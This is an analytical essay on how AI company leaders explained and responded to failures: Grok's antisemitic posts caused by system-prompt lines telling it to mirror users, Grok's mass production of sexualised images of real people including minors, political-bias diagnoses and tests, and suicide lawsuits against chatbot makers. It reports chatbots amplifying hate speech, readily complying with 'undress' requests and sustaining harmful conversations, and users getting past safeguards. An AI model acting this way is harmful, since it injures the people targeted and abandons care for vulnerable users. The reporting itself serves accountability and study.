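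xAI's staff identified three harmful instructions by removing parts of Grok's prompt and testing the results. The first was to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

These lines could have strengthened one another's effects. Suppose someone posts a sneering joke about a Jewish surname and tags Grok. Grok has to reflect the tone, so it sneers too. The instruction to be engaging makes a refusal less likely, because refusing would be dull, and the line about political correctness weakens the usual reason to hold back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, whose tone its next reply has to match. xAI similarly wrote that the lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values"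 and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech.

xAI explained well what went wrong with the prompt. Within four days, it published a timeline and a specific cause identified through experiments, and it didn't blame an employee. It also said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Musk's comment partly agrees with the apology, because a bot instructed to mirror its users is easy to manipulate. But he didn't mention that the instructions were xAI's own, so someone who read only his post would mostly blame the people who had provoked Grok. On July 13, he complained that the internet contained a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller right-wing one (quoted in Maginative, 2025), which suggests that he also saw a problem in the training data. The apology could have given an engineer a clear idea of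 where to start preventing the next failure, but Musk's posts could not.

### Objections to the official account

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget noted that in some cases nobody had prompted Grok's references to the Nazis. Mirroring the thread can't explain hatred that wasn't already in it. xAI's instruction not to be afraid of offending people might explain it, but then xAI caused the problem rather than the users.

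xAI also presented as a relic an idea that it was still pursuing. The retired line about political correctness closely resembled the one it had deliberately added that weekend. Even after the apology, the prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, which called the company's explanation "a flimsy excuse". That seems too harsh, because the old lines may well have done most of the damage. But blaming them doesn't show that the new one was harmless. Requiring evidence is sensible, but Grok itself has to judge what counts as evidence.

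In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the posts came from "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. Either the company didn't evaluate this update properly or its evaluations didn't reveal that the chatbot would praise Hitler. Lim didn't say which in the passages that Jewish Insider published. She said that xAI had since added more pre-release tests, so it had apparently found a gap.

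The lawmakers had also asked why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data. Lim answered that the underlying model was unaffected. The timing supports her, since the trouble began soon after the update. But instructions can only bring out what a model is capable of, and Grok was trained partly on posts from X. A model with different training might have refused to praise Hitler even when given the same instructions.

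### What employees wrote on Slack

Business Insider saw Slack messages in which xAI employees discussed the July posts. Some were angry, and some were embarrassed by how the company had responded. One announced that they were resigning. Others saw the episode as normal for a new technology.

These messages are unusually good evidence of what staff thought because employees wrote them to colleagues at the time, whereas most of the evidence from staff at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI comes from later interviews. They also show that at least some people at xAI were willing to criticise the company where colleagues could read it. But a few leaked messages can't show how common each view was, partly because employees who were frightened or didn't care probably wrote nothing.

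By July 2025, a chatbot praising Hitler was no longer an ordinary problem for a leading AI company. The calmer employees had a point, because such failures had once been common. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an expert named Hall says that language models repeatedly produced antisemitic or Islamophobic speech before November 2022. But companies had since put a lot of work into preventing this, and OpenAI was paying large numbers of people to remove toxic material from its training data. Anyone who still thought the problem was ordinary would have had little reason to ask why xAI's tests had missed it.

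### The sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so users could tag Grok under a photograph and ask it to change the person's clothes. Many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, of which about 23,000 seemed to show children (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, *Washington Post*).

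Musk was slow to take Grok's sexual deepfakes seriously. On January 2, he wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" at Grok's picture of a toaster in a bikini, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The next day, he warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 14, he said he wasn't aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok: "Literally zero." He said that Grok makes images only when users ask, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected.

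Musk's denial covered only nudity, so it could have been true and still missed what was wrong with Grok's images of young people. The research group AI Forensics had examined 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 2%, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. These included 30 of young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, according to Fortune (2026). "Hacking" was also a poor description of requests that Grok readily granted. One person who worked on the image generator told the *Post* that they had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the previous spring, and that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

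xAI's first fix was to limit image-making on X to paying subscribers, which Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) dates to January 9. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures without changing what Grok would draw for them. On January 14, the company said it had blocked everyone on X from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. That was a better fix, though the *Post* found that Americans could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app.

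xAI continued to blame users. In July 2026, it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then owned xAI. The company answered that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten those safeguards (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Apart from what users did, this explanation identifies nothing that went wrong at the company, so it counts as blaming under the test used for the earlier episodes.

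Some of the users had committed serious crimes, and the company was right to want them prosecuted. But the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material has said xAI's reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless.

### Who had warned about the images?

Safety teams at X had repeatedly told managers that the company's AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the *Post*'s sources. The teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people.

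The people who labelled Grok's training data had seen signs of the problem too. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers before the scandal. Twelve described large amounts of explicit material, including requests for AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*. Even a refused request would have been a useful warning of what users would try once the tools were part of X.

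At a meeting shortly before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator, according to one source quoted by Gold in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Around that time, three people who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. Gold reports no connection between their departures and the meeting other than the timing.

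At other meetings, Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. During the scandal, he boasted that Grok was reaching the top of app store rankings. Average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than over the same dates in December. Employees who watched those numbers could have concluded that the scandal was good for business.

After Grok's failures, xAI tried to recruit more AI safety staff and advertised new jobs, including one building systems to detect abuse and threats to children. If xAI filled these jobs and let the new staff delay a product, they could do more to prevent failures than another instruction in the system prompt would.

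### Layoffs and departures

In September 2025, xAI deactivated the Slack accounts of at least nine senior people on the team that oversaw about 1,500 data annotators. Annotators also lost their jobs that month. In *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*, Al-Sibai reports that supervisors called workers in one at a time to ask how they added value, which caused a "sense of panic". She wondered whether the managers were being punished for the July posts but said the reason was unknown. No evidence connects the deactivations to the posts, though some annotators may also have wondered about a link.

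Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on safety, also left that September. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning that Grok could encourage discrimination or help people build weapons of mass destruction. He had been re-evaluating Grok's political bias since July and was about to present his findings. Kim blames his supervisor, the cofounder Jimmy Ba, who allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. According to the suit, Musk had ordered proper safety testing and once intervened when Ba tried to avoid it (TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026)). This is only Kim's account, and xAI didn't immediately respond to TechCrunch's questions.

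Ba and another cofounder, Tony Wu, left in February 2026. By then, six of the twelve founders had gone. Both men thanked Musk in warm farewells, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* (2026). Musk said that some recent departures were part of a reorganisation. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told the remaining staff (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)). Others left to start companies, which was easier because xAI's merger with SpaceX had made their shares valuable.

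Two former employees criticized xAI anonymously in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, and that many colleagues were disillusioned by the disregard for it and by Grok's sexual content. The other said that Musk saw safety as censorship, and that "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Both also complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals.

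The former employees' description of Musk is hard to reconcile with Kim's, in which Musk wanted the tests and Ba resisted them. Both accounts could be partly right if Musk insisted on the tests the law requires but disliked limits on what Grok could say or draw. Kim and the former employees all describe a company where it was risky to press a safety concern.

### The best case for xAI

xAI may have blamed individuals in February and May because individuals were responsible. If one person changed the prompt without permission, a statement that "our process failed" would have left out something important. The company didn't name either employee, and Babuschkin said the first one had meant well.

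xAI also became more open after each of the first three failures. In February, users had to get the prompt out of Grok themselves. In May, the company promised to publish it, and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* called this a helpful step. In July, xAI identified the exact lines it considered responsible, which is more than Google did after Gemini's images. Tom Suozzi, a Democrat who had helped lead the lawmakers' complaint, said he was "encouraged" by Lim's thorough response. Grok also answers people in public on X, so outsiders see mistakes that might stay in a private chat with another company's model.

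This is a good defence of how xAI handled the July failure after it happened, but it works less well for the images. Grok did what users asked, people inside the company had seen the danger, and the chief executive wanted fewer restrictions. No employee had broken a rule, and no old code had come back. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can build safeguards that check whether an image contains a child, but acknowledged that they slow the system down and sometimes block harmless requests. Leaders have to decide whether to accept those drawbacks, and Musk could have explained why xAI hadn't accepted them.

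### What would repeated blame teach?

The two employees whom xAI blamed in 2025 had behaved differently. The one in February made a well-meant change that nobody stopped, and would probably pass the substitution test, since another engineer might easily have done the same. The one in May bypassed a review, and if they did so knowingly, the company could discipline them even under a just culture. By treating both cases as misconduct, xAI made it harder for staff to tell misconduct from an honest mistake.

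Staff could have learned a useful habit from this, getting a second person to approve any change to the prompt, though xAI's new controls were supposed to require that after May anyway. They could also have learned to keep quiet about their own mistakes. Babuschkin's remark about OpenAI may have especially discouraged people who had come from other AI companies, because he treated the error as a sign that the newcomer didn't yet belong. Fast and Tiedens found that people who see a leader blame others may also become quicker to do it themselves.

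In their public explanations, xAI's leaders never asked whether Musk's wishes had contributed to a failure. Babuschkin ruled this out in February, and he may have been right. But Musk had promoted the July update and objected to the limits on images. One of Field's sources also said xAI often decided what to release in a company-wide group chat that included him. An engineer in that chat would have to object in front of the chief executive and all her colleagues. If she stayed silent and the release went badly, she could at least say she had done what Musk wanted.

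## How do leaders' political commitments shape the diagnosis of bias?

When a chatbot gives a politically slanted answer, leaders with strong public views may look first for the cause those views predict. A leader who thinks the media lean left will suspect left-wing training data, and one who has championed diversity will suspect that a good policy was badly applied. Staff who watch this would learn which explanations are welcome. A politically motivated diagnosis can still be right, since a leader who looks in only one place may find the real cause there.

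If the hypothesis is right, leaders will name a cause before anyone has investigated. They will treat errors that favour their own side as accidents and errors against it as ideology, and their fixes will move the model towards their own opinions. It would count against the hypothesis if a leader publicly named a cause that embarrassed his own side, investigated slants in both directions equally thoroughly, or left alone an accurate answer that he disliked.

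### Gemini and the politics of Google's staff

Prabhakar Raghavan attributed Gemini's historically inaccurate images to an oversight in tuning. Critics blamed the politics of Google's staff and said employees had been afraid to question the results. Donald Trump later made a similar complaint about the whole industry, saying that AI companies under Joe Biden "had to hire all woke people", according to The Verge.

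Both sides agree that Google added diversity to Gemini's images on purpose, but they disagree about why nobody stopped it when it went too far. If Gemini had instead drawn medieval African kings as white, Google would probably have caught the error before launch, because it had tuned the feature to avoid that kind of mistake. The company's commitments may well have influenced which errors its testers looked for, even if nobody consciously put ideology above accuracy.

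Google's leaders' response to the failure doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Sundar Pichai called the output biased, and Sergey Brin volunteered that the model often leaned left. Leaders protecting a political position would have been slower to say either. But none of Google's leaders publicly addressed whether employees had felt able to object, and a technical explanation couldn't resolve that part of the charge.

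### What xAI asked its annotators to look for

xAI blamed Grok's political failures in 2025 on two employees' unapproved edits and some old code. Those explanations left out what the company was training Grok to do. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published that February, drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. It describes the instructions xAI gave its annotators, the workers who rate a chatbot's answers during training.

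The training document told workers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It listed topics that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including "social phobias" such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism. In a later project on "political neutrality", workers trained Grok to watch for creeping political correctness, such as using the term LGBTQ+ unprompted, and to be more open to ideas that people might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

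The document's worked examples would have taught annotators more than its principles did. In one, Grok listed what the US government was doing about the border, and xAI marked the answer as a violation because it left out the government's critics. In another, Grok said that people can be racist against white people, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI marked this as a violation too, because the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". Since the first answer failed for omitting another viewpoint and the second largely for adding one, an annotator could reasonably have concluded that the rule depended on whose viewpoint it was.

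However, the same document also told annotators to "be unbiased", and it praised an answer that called the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person black, antiquated and overly simplistic. One worker with experience elsewhere in the industry said this was "just very normal work". But four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One of them described the aim as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought xAI had designed the training to filter out left-leaning staff. These are only a few of the roughly 1,000 workers xAI had at the time, but their accounts are direct evidence that some staff had formed a view of which diagnoses of bias xAI wanted.

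Nobody has shown that these instructions contributed to Grok's praise of Hitler in July. Still, people who spend their days looking for one kind of bias are probably worse at noticing the opposite kind, as may have happened at Google. xAI's apology covered the prompt but not how the company had trained its annotators.

### Musk's complaints and Grok's answers

Elon Musk's reactions to individual answers support the hypothesis best. In June 2025, Grok wrote in reply to a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. He immediately blamed legacy media for an answer that may not have been an error.

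Another user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, which is one of his own concerns, as WUSF (2025) notes.

To measure how far such fixes went, reporters at the *New York Times* put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With a prompt from July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Incidents and deaths are different measures, so this doesn't strictly contradict what Grok had said in June, but it was much closer to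 what Musk wanted to hear.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk probably didn't want the leftward shift, so the results partly reflect how imprecisely a system prompt controls a model's answers.

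On July 12, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "MechaHitler". He said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). This counts slightly against the hypothesis that leaders' politics shape how they diagnose bias, because he acknowledged errors in both directions. A day later, however, he was complaining mainly about the amount of left-wing material on the internet.

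### Do language models really lean left?

Meta had named the same cause in April 2025, when it released Llama 4. It wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the "types of training data available on the internet", according to Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke*. EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions* reports that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7%.

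Meta's diagnosis was convenient for the company because it didn't attribute the bias to anyone who worked there. Experts in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought Meta was catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI, and Axios noted that Llama had already given the most right-wing authoritarian answers in one comparison. 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* objected that Meta focused on left-leaning bias, although far more research had documented discrimination by race, gender and nationality.

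The complaint that models lean left has a good deal of truth in it. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that this average wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

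In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked chatbots more than two dozen political questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested but still leaned left more often than right. Gab, a right-wing social network, promotes its chatbot Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

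Gab's chatbot, Arya, counts strongly against Trump's theory about hiring, because Gab is very unlikely to have hired people to make Arya progressive. Shared training data is a likelier cause of chatbots' general progressive lean, and Musk and Meta were probably right on that point. Gemini's pictures are a different case, because Google had added the diversity deliberately.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

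Trump made his diagnosis official on July 23, 2025, in the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites as failures Gemini's historical pictures, a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and one that wouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

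All three errors lean in the same political direction. The order doesn't mention that Grok had praised Hitler fifteen days earlier. It asserts that Google's model changed the race of popes and Vikings because its makers had trained it to put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. Raghavan had described an oversight, and the order gives no evidence for its different explanation. By the test applied to Google and xAI, the government's diagnosis looks motivated.

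The rules are milder than the order's title. They cover only what the government buys, and a vendor can largely satisfy the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, left out the order's description of diversity policies as a "dogma". It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules.

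By October 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its standard AI contract clause but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A company that can't tell what the government will count as ideological has a reason to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes.

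### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured bias

In late 2025, two companies published tests that anyone could compare with their leaders' claims. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A separate model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

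GPT-5's models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, which included GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). OpenAI also reported the awkward result that angry liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than angry conservative ones did. It estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias, but this was less informative because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, that figure would still allow bias in up to a tenth of the political responses.

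Anthropic's test measures something else. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican, and a Claude model judged whether both got equally good help. These are the shares of pairs that passed:

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
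| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, though it published the method and found that GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed 92% of the time. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of responses in which one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4 also refused 9% of requests, the most of any model, whereas Meta had reported a rate under 2% using its own questions.

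OpenAI and Anthropic tested one reply at a time and varied the question but not the person asking it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 longer conversations in which invented users first revealed their politics. Both companies promise neutrality, but their models treated the two sides differently. On abortion, GPT took liberal positions with strongly liberal users and positions near the middle with strong conservatives. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in only about 3% of those to everyone else.

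Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok on a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). When Grok 3 took a position in February 2026, it averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives, so it agreed with both. By July, Grok 4.3 was giving strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7, while still agreeing with conservatives. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so the averages show almost none of this change. Timoneda couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change, though it matches Musk's public statements.

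### Money, pressure and mistakes

Commercial motives, as well as leaders' convictions, could explain a one-sided diagnosis of bias. Otto Kässi, who has studied data annotation, told Business Insider that xAI's approach let Grok stand out from every other chatbot and that there seemed to be an audience for it. A chief executive with no political commitments might have made the same choice. Meta's commercial and political motives are hard to separate because, according to Gizmodo, Mark Zuckerberg was courting the administration in the hope of lighter regulation.

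Government pressure could also explain why companies began to publish bias tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic released its results as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", although Anthropic had reported political-bias assessments for each new model since February 2025, months before the order. The pressure can have little to do with a model's output. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its systems without restriction, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

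Engineering error explains some details that politics can't, such as why a third of Grok's answers moved left and why the Hitler posts began soon after a code update. It doesn't explain why Musk objected to the answer about deadly violence. That objection is the hardest evidence to explain unless his politics shaped his diagnosis, and nothing comparable has come out about Google's leaders.

### Choosing the measure before the incident

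A leader who picks a measure of bias after a scandal can find one to support almost any claim, because tests of bias disagree. Grok was even-handed on Anthropic's test, slightly right of centre in *PoliticsBench* and more often left-leaning on the *Post*'s test. Platformer reported that Musk has shared research that put Grok closer to the centre than its rivals.

A company could prevent this by agreeing on the questions, the grader and the acceptable scores in advance, and running the test before every change to the model or its prompt. Suppose xAI had 200 pairs of questions, and the questions in each pair differed only in which party they mentioned. Before a change to the prompt, Grok favours Democrats in 12 pairs and Republicans in 10. Afterwards it favours Democrats in 9 and Republicans in 45. The new prompt has made Grok partisan, whatever the chief executive thinks of the media, and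 engineers can remove its lines one at a time to find out which caused the change. An engineer can report a score that everyone had agreed to use, which is easier than telling the chief executive that his politics caused the problem.

The measure also needs some questions with factual answers, because balance and accuracy can conflict. If right-wing violence has killed more people, an answer that treats the two sides as equal is wrong. A test of written answers also wouldn't have detected the problem with Gemini's pictures.

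Someone still has to choose the questions, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. If a company trains its models to pass its own test, the score also gradually becomes a worse measure of bias, a problem known as Goodhart's law. OpenAI built its evaluation for training as well as testing. An outside body could reduce both problems by keeping some of the questions secret and publishing any changes to the rest. The federal rules don't require this. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of the vendors' own bias tests, so a company can still submit the test that makes its model look best, much as Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that made the model look better.

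## How have leaders responded to lawsuits over users' suicides?

Families began suing AI companies over suicides in October 2024, and by December 2026 OpenAI alone faced dozens of suits over deaths and other harm. A company that is sued usually expresses sympathy in public, changes its product and denies responsibility in court. Its employees can see all three responses and may wonder which of them reflect what their leaders believe.

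### The main cases

Megan Garcia brought the first of these suits after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with invented characters. She also sued Google, which had hired the app's founders. These are the main cases so far:

| Case | Filed | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024, federal court in Florida | Character.AI's chatbots contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
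| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025, San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Part of a coordinated California proceeding since February 2026 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 2025, California state courts | ChatGPT contributed to four deaths and to psychological injuries in three other users | Part of the same proceeding |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | December 2025, federal court in San Francisco | ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a man who had killed his mother | A judge refused to pause it in April 2026 |
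| North Carolina parents v. Google | 2026 | Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter's plan for suicide | Moved to federal court in California in November 2026 |
| Habib v. OpenAI | October 2026, San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon | Part of the coordinated proceeding |

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve suits before one judge, including the Raines' and the seven from November. OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the judge to expect 50 or more. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1. The Lyons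 case continues separately because the federal judge had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve it (Daily Journal, 2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas then sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot gave harmful advice and was addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

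### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI first responded publicly to Garcia's suit by saying it was heartbroken and offering the family its condolences. It also announced safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In court, it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. The judge didn't accept this and let most of the claims proceed.

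The company went much further in October 2025, when it announced that by November 25 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and that until then it would limit them to two hours a day. This was a bigger change than any OpenAI made, because those conversations were the main thing the app offered. It also addressed the danger Garcia had described, so in practice it was a learning response. But it came a year after her suit, when regulators were also asking about children's use of chatbots, so an employee couldn't easily tell whether the leaders had changed their minds or given in to pressure.

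Garcia's case was settled, so no jury decided who was at fault. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits over minors' deaths and serious trouble with revenue. People at other AI companies could conclude that excluding teenagers ruins a company, or that waiting so long to exclude them does. The bankruptcy doesn't favour either conclusion, since the company might have failed anyway.

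Google responded to Garcia's suit by saying that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never helped design or manage its models. It can't use that defence for Gemini, which it makes itself. The North Carolina parents allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops, which led their daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) points out that, while facing these allegations, Google joined Meta and TikTok in suing to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction. The law covers a different kind of product, and the companies may have reasonable objections to it, but Google's employees could see their employer opposing protections for minors while being sued over harm to a child.

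### OpenAI's condolences and changes to ChatGPT

When Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, the company extended its "deepest sympathies" and said it was reviewing the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The same day, it published a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most". In the post, OpenAI promised to refine how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

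In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Those tests address the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August, so they are better evidence of learning than another general promise of safeguards.

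### The argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT

OpenAI filed its formal answer to the Raines' lawsuit on November 25, 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

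The filing also listed possible causes of the death, including "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI said Raine had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and by getting around its safety measures. PC Gamer quotes a passage in which the company noted that its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

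Without Adam's history and conduct, this account includes nothing that OpenAI should have done differently. By that test, the filing is a blaming response directed at Adam, who was 16 when he died. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", even in Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

There are good reasons to read the filing less harshly. A defendant normally has to state its defences in its answer or risk losing them, and misuse is a standard defence in suits over products. Lawyers join alternatives with "and/or" to keep their options open, so the list may be very weak evidence of what Altman or anyone else at OpenAI believed. The company also had a legitimate reason to discuss Adam's history, because the family has to prove that ChatGPT helped cause his death.

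But the argument about the rules is weak even as a legal argument. It's hard to see how OpenAI could find this kind of use "unforeseeable" when it had written a policy against it and trained ChatGPT to handle it. Before the Raines sued, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT not to end conversations about suicide, because users found it jarring when it did. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking while directing people to helplines. OpenAI had therefore chosen for such conversations to continue, which may be sensible, since someone in a crisis could feel abandoned if the conversation suddenly stopped.

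The 100 referrals don't clearly help OpenAI either. They are evidence that the safeguard was operating, but they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger when it had no way to alert a parent. The family says in its suit that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

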